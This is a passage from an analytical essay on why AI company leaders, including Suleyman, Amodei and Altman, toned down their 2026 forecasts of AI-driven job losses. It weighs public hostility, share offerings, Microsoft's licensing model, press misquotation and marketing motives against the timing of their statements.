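Hostility doesn't always make leaders soften their tone. Amodei and Gates both issued warnings in the months after the boos. In January, Amodei had treated public anger as a reason for billionaires to support higher taxes, because they would otherwise get "a bad version designed by a mob".

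If hostility explains Suleyman's change in tone, he should be gentler with the public than with business audiences. So far he has been, giving his boldest forecasts to the Financial Times and at Fortune's conference, and his vaguest to Patel, who said his listeners wanted him to push back. But that is only three appearances, and Patel read Suleyman's own words back to him, which would make most people more careful.

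### The share offerings

Rogelberg noted on 26 May that OpenAI and Anthropic, each with an estimated valuation of $1 trillion, were reportedly preparing initial public offerings (IPOs), their first sales of shares to the public. The Decoder's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei walk back their AI job apocalypse predictions* said the change in tone had come "just in time".

Investors might well prefer reassurance, since a chief executive who predicts mass unemployment invites regulation and new taxes. But the prediction can also attract them, because if AI did the work of half of all junior office staff, its makers could hope to collect part of those workers' wages. So it is not obvious which message would raise the share price.

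The timing of Amodei's statements doesn't fit this explanation. Anthropic (2026) submitted a confidential draft of its share registration to the American regulator on 1 June. Amodei then had more reason to be reassuring than he'd had in early May, but nine days later he published his warning about "significant enduring job loss".

Anthropic's prospectus, which describes the company to investors, became public on 26 October. *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) reports that the risks listed include job displacement. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a warning that AI could "concentrate power and wealth both within and between countries". The risk section was more than four times as long as the one Meta published when it went public, according to word counts in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary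 risks* (Mills, 2026).

This is weaker evidence of candour than it seems. Shareholders can sue a company that hid a risk from them, so a long list of risks protects the company. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* (2026) that such filings commonly contain sprawling lists of risks. Chakravorti also points out that the harms appear in the document only as possible costs to Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that the company played down the danger to sound as normal as possible. Anthropic's website for investors gave the most prominence to faster growth and cures for major diseases, "if managed well". Amodei's June essay is better evidence of what he thinks, because no securities law required him to write it.

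Going public may still make Anthropic's executives more guarded. According to Chakravorti, the company warned investors that opponents in a lawsuit could cite its past statements about AI's dangers. Nolan includes Amodei's reputation among the five risks that stood out.

Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that it had closed its initial public offering, selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each for about $93.5 billion. The price was above the expected range and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share* (Ortutay, 2026). Amodei's warnings didn't prevent a successful sale, though nobody knows what investors would have paid without them.

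OpenAI has not yet sold shares to the public. By 29 June it was reportedly considering a delay until 2027 because Altman was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*). In September, Altman said the company wouldn't rush (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) now puts the offering in the first half of next year. OpenAI is meanwhile trying to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. It lowered both figures after investors showed less interest than it had expected.

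OpenAI's public offering has therefore been ahead of Altman the whole time he has been reassuring people. If that is why he softened, he should become gloomier once the shares are trading, whatever happens to employment.

The motive doesn't apply to Microsoft in the same way, because its shares have traded publicly for decades. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI means it would gain from a successful offering, but it already owned that stake in February, so the stake can't explain why Suleyman sounded different in June.

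### Microsoft's customers

Microsoft has a commercial motive of its own. Suleyman told Patel that 493 of the 500 largest companies store and process most of their data on its systems. Microsoft charges many of these employers per user, so staff cuts could reduce its revenue. "Tasks, not jobs" suits Microsoft because it promises employers savings on labour without those cuts. Smith acknowledged this interest in his June essay, which TechSpot quotes: "If the world's people don't have jobs, then neither do we."

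Microsoft has less interest in keeping its customers' staff numbers stable than Smith suggested. If a company with 1,000 employees pays Microsoft $30 a month for each of them and then uses AI to cut 300 jobs, Microsoft loses $108,000 a year. But if each of those jobs cost $100,000 a year, the company saves $30 million a year, and Microsoft could recover its loss by charging less than half a percent of those savings for the AI.

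Microsoft might even keep charging per user. *Satya Nadella says AI agents deserve real "identities"* (Okemwa, 2026) reports that Nadella wants companies to give AI agents identities, as they do human employees. These identities are accounts that determine which files and programs an agent may use. If Microsoft charged for each account, it could still collect a licence fee when a company replaced an accountant with an agent.

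A bigger weakness of this explanation is that Microsoft had the same customers in February as in June. Suleyman's job changed slightly in March, when he gave up Copilot to concentrate on models, including ones tuned for businesses. That might have made him more careful about alarming his customers' staff. But he still had that job in December, when he predicted that AI would exceed people at many office tasks and show "great judgment and taste".

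If sales explain the change in tone, Microsoft's reassurances about jobs should depend on how it charges customers. If it earned most of its money from the work agents do rather than from per-user fees, its executives would have less reason to insist that roles will survive.

### Exaggeration by the press

Headlines in February had replaced Suleyman's "tasks" with "jobs", so he could sound milder in June by repeating what he had said. Rogelberg and The Decoder similarly left "entry-level" out of Amodei's forecast about white-collar jobs.

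This explains only part of the change. In the full quotations, Suleyman's views on jobs barely change, but he declined to confirm his deadline, and Altman said he had been wrong.

After four months of reports that he had predicted the end of office jobs, Suleyman may also have been reluctant to repeat any version of the forecast. His correction did little to stop the exaggeration. Five days after the Decoder interview, TechSpot still reported, in an article about Smith, that Suleyman had predicted AI would take "most" white-collar jobs within 12 to 18 months.

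### Were the warnings marketing?

Some critics think the alarming forecasts were advertisements. A company that predicts its product will do the work of most lawyers is also claiming that the product is very good. Davis, writing for UTS, attributed Suleyman's forecast to an "AI hype train" and compared its reappearance in May to tabloid stories about giant sharks.

The charge is plausible for the February forecast, which Suleyman gave to a newspaper that many employers read. Bold forecasts also help to justify heavy spending. Mills reports that Anthropic has made $750 billion in computing commitments, which it can pay for only if AI takes over a lot of valuable work.

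But a forecast can be both sincere and good for business. Suleyman was telling technology founders that machines would make entire roles redundant years before he had any office software to sell. The warnings were also poor advertising in some ways, because they frightened many of the product's intended users. Before Anthropic published its prospectus, Gizmodo cited a CNBC report that the document would treat public antipathy to AI and data centres as a "key risk factor". If Amodei's warnings contributed to that antipathy, they increased a risk to his own company's business.

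The charge that AI leaders predicted job losses as marketing is also hard to reconcile with the charge that they stopped because of share offerings, since together they attribute opposite behavior to the same wish to make their companies look valuable. Both could be true if the leaders were trying to impress customers in 2025 and public investors in 2026. But neither the warnings nor their absence is evidence of greed if greed can explain both equally well.

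A better test is whether the people who warn accept any cost. Smith told Axios that some social media companies had called for legislation over the past decade and then opposed every bill in Congress. In April, OpenAI proposed taxes on automated labour and on the returns from AI, and in May its foundation committed $250 million to help workers and communities through the disruption. That commitment is a real cost, but it is only 0.02 percent of the valuation OpenAI now wants. Supporting a bill to tax automated labour would be much stronger evidence that the company means what it says.

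### What the timing can and cannot show

Most of the possible causes arrived within a few weeks of each other.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 May | Amodei says the remaining human part of a job may expand |
| During May | Graduates boo speakers who praise AI |
| 26 May | Altman says he was wrong about entry-level jobs |
| 1 June | Anthropic submits its draft share registration |
| 8 June | Decoder publishes Suleyman's interview |
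| 10 June | Smith publishes his essay; Amodei warns of lasting job losses |

Dates can rule out a cause that came too late. Smith's essay can't have prompted an interview that Suleyman had already given, and graduation ceremonies held after 5 May can't have prompted what Amodei said that day. When several possible causes were present at the same time, though, the dates don't show which of them changed the tone. Companies prepare a share offering for months, so the date of a filing doesn't show when their executives started to speak more carefully.

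Even a motive present at the right time may have made no difference. David Solomon, the chief executive of Goldman Sachs, argued in a New York Times essay in the spring that fears of an AI jobs crisis were overblown. Goldman was one of two banks that supplied copies of the prospectus when Anthropic priced its shares in November (Anthropic, 2026), so he had a business reason to be reassuring. But Rogelberg reports that he had been making the same argument since at least late 2025. Someone who knew only about the essay and the share sale might conclude that the deal had shaped his opinion.

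Suleyman had already separated tasks from jobs when he spoke to Mogilko in November 2025, before the boos and the press's misquoting of his forecast, so he didn't invent the distinction in June to calm an angry public. But his refusal to confirm the deadline was new in June, and hostility may explain it.
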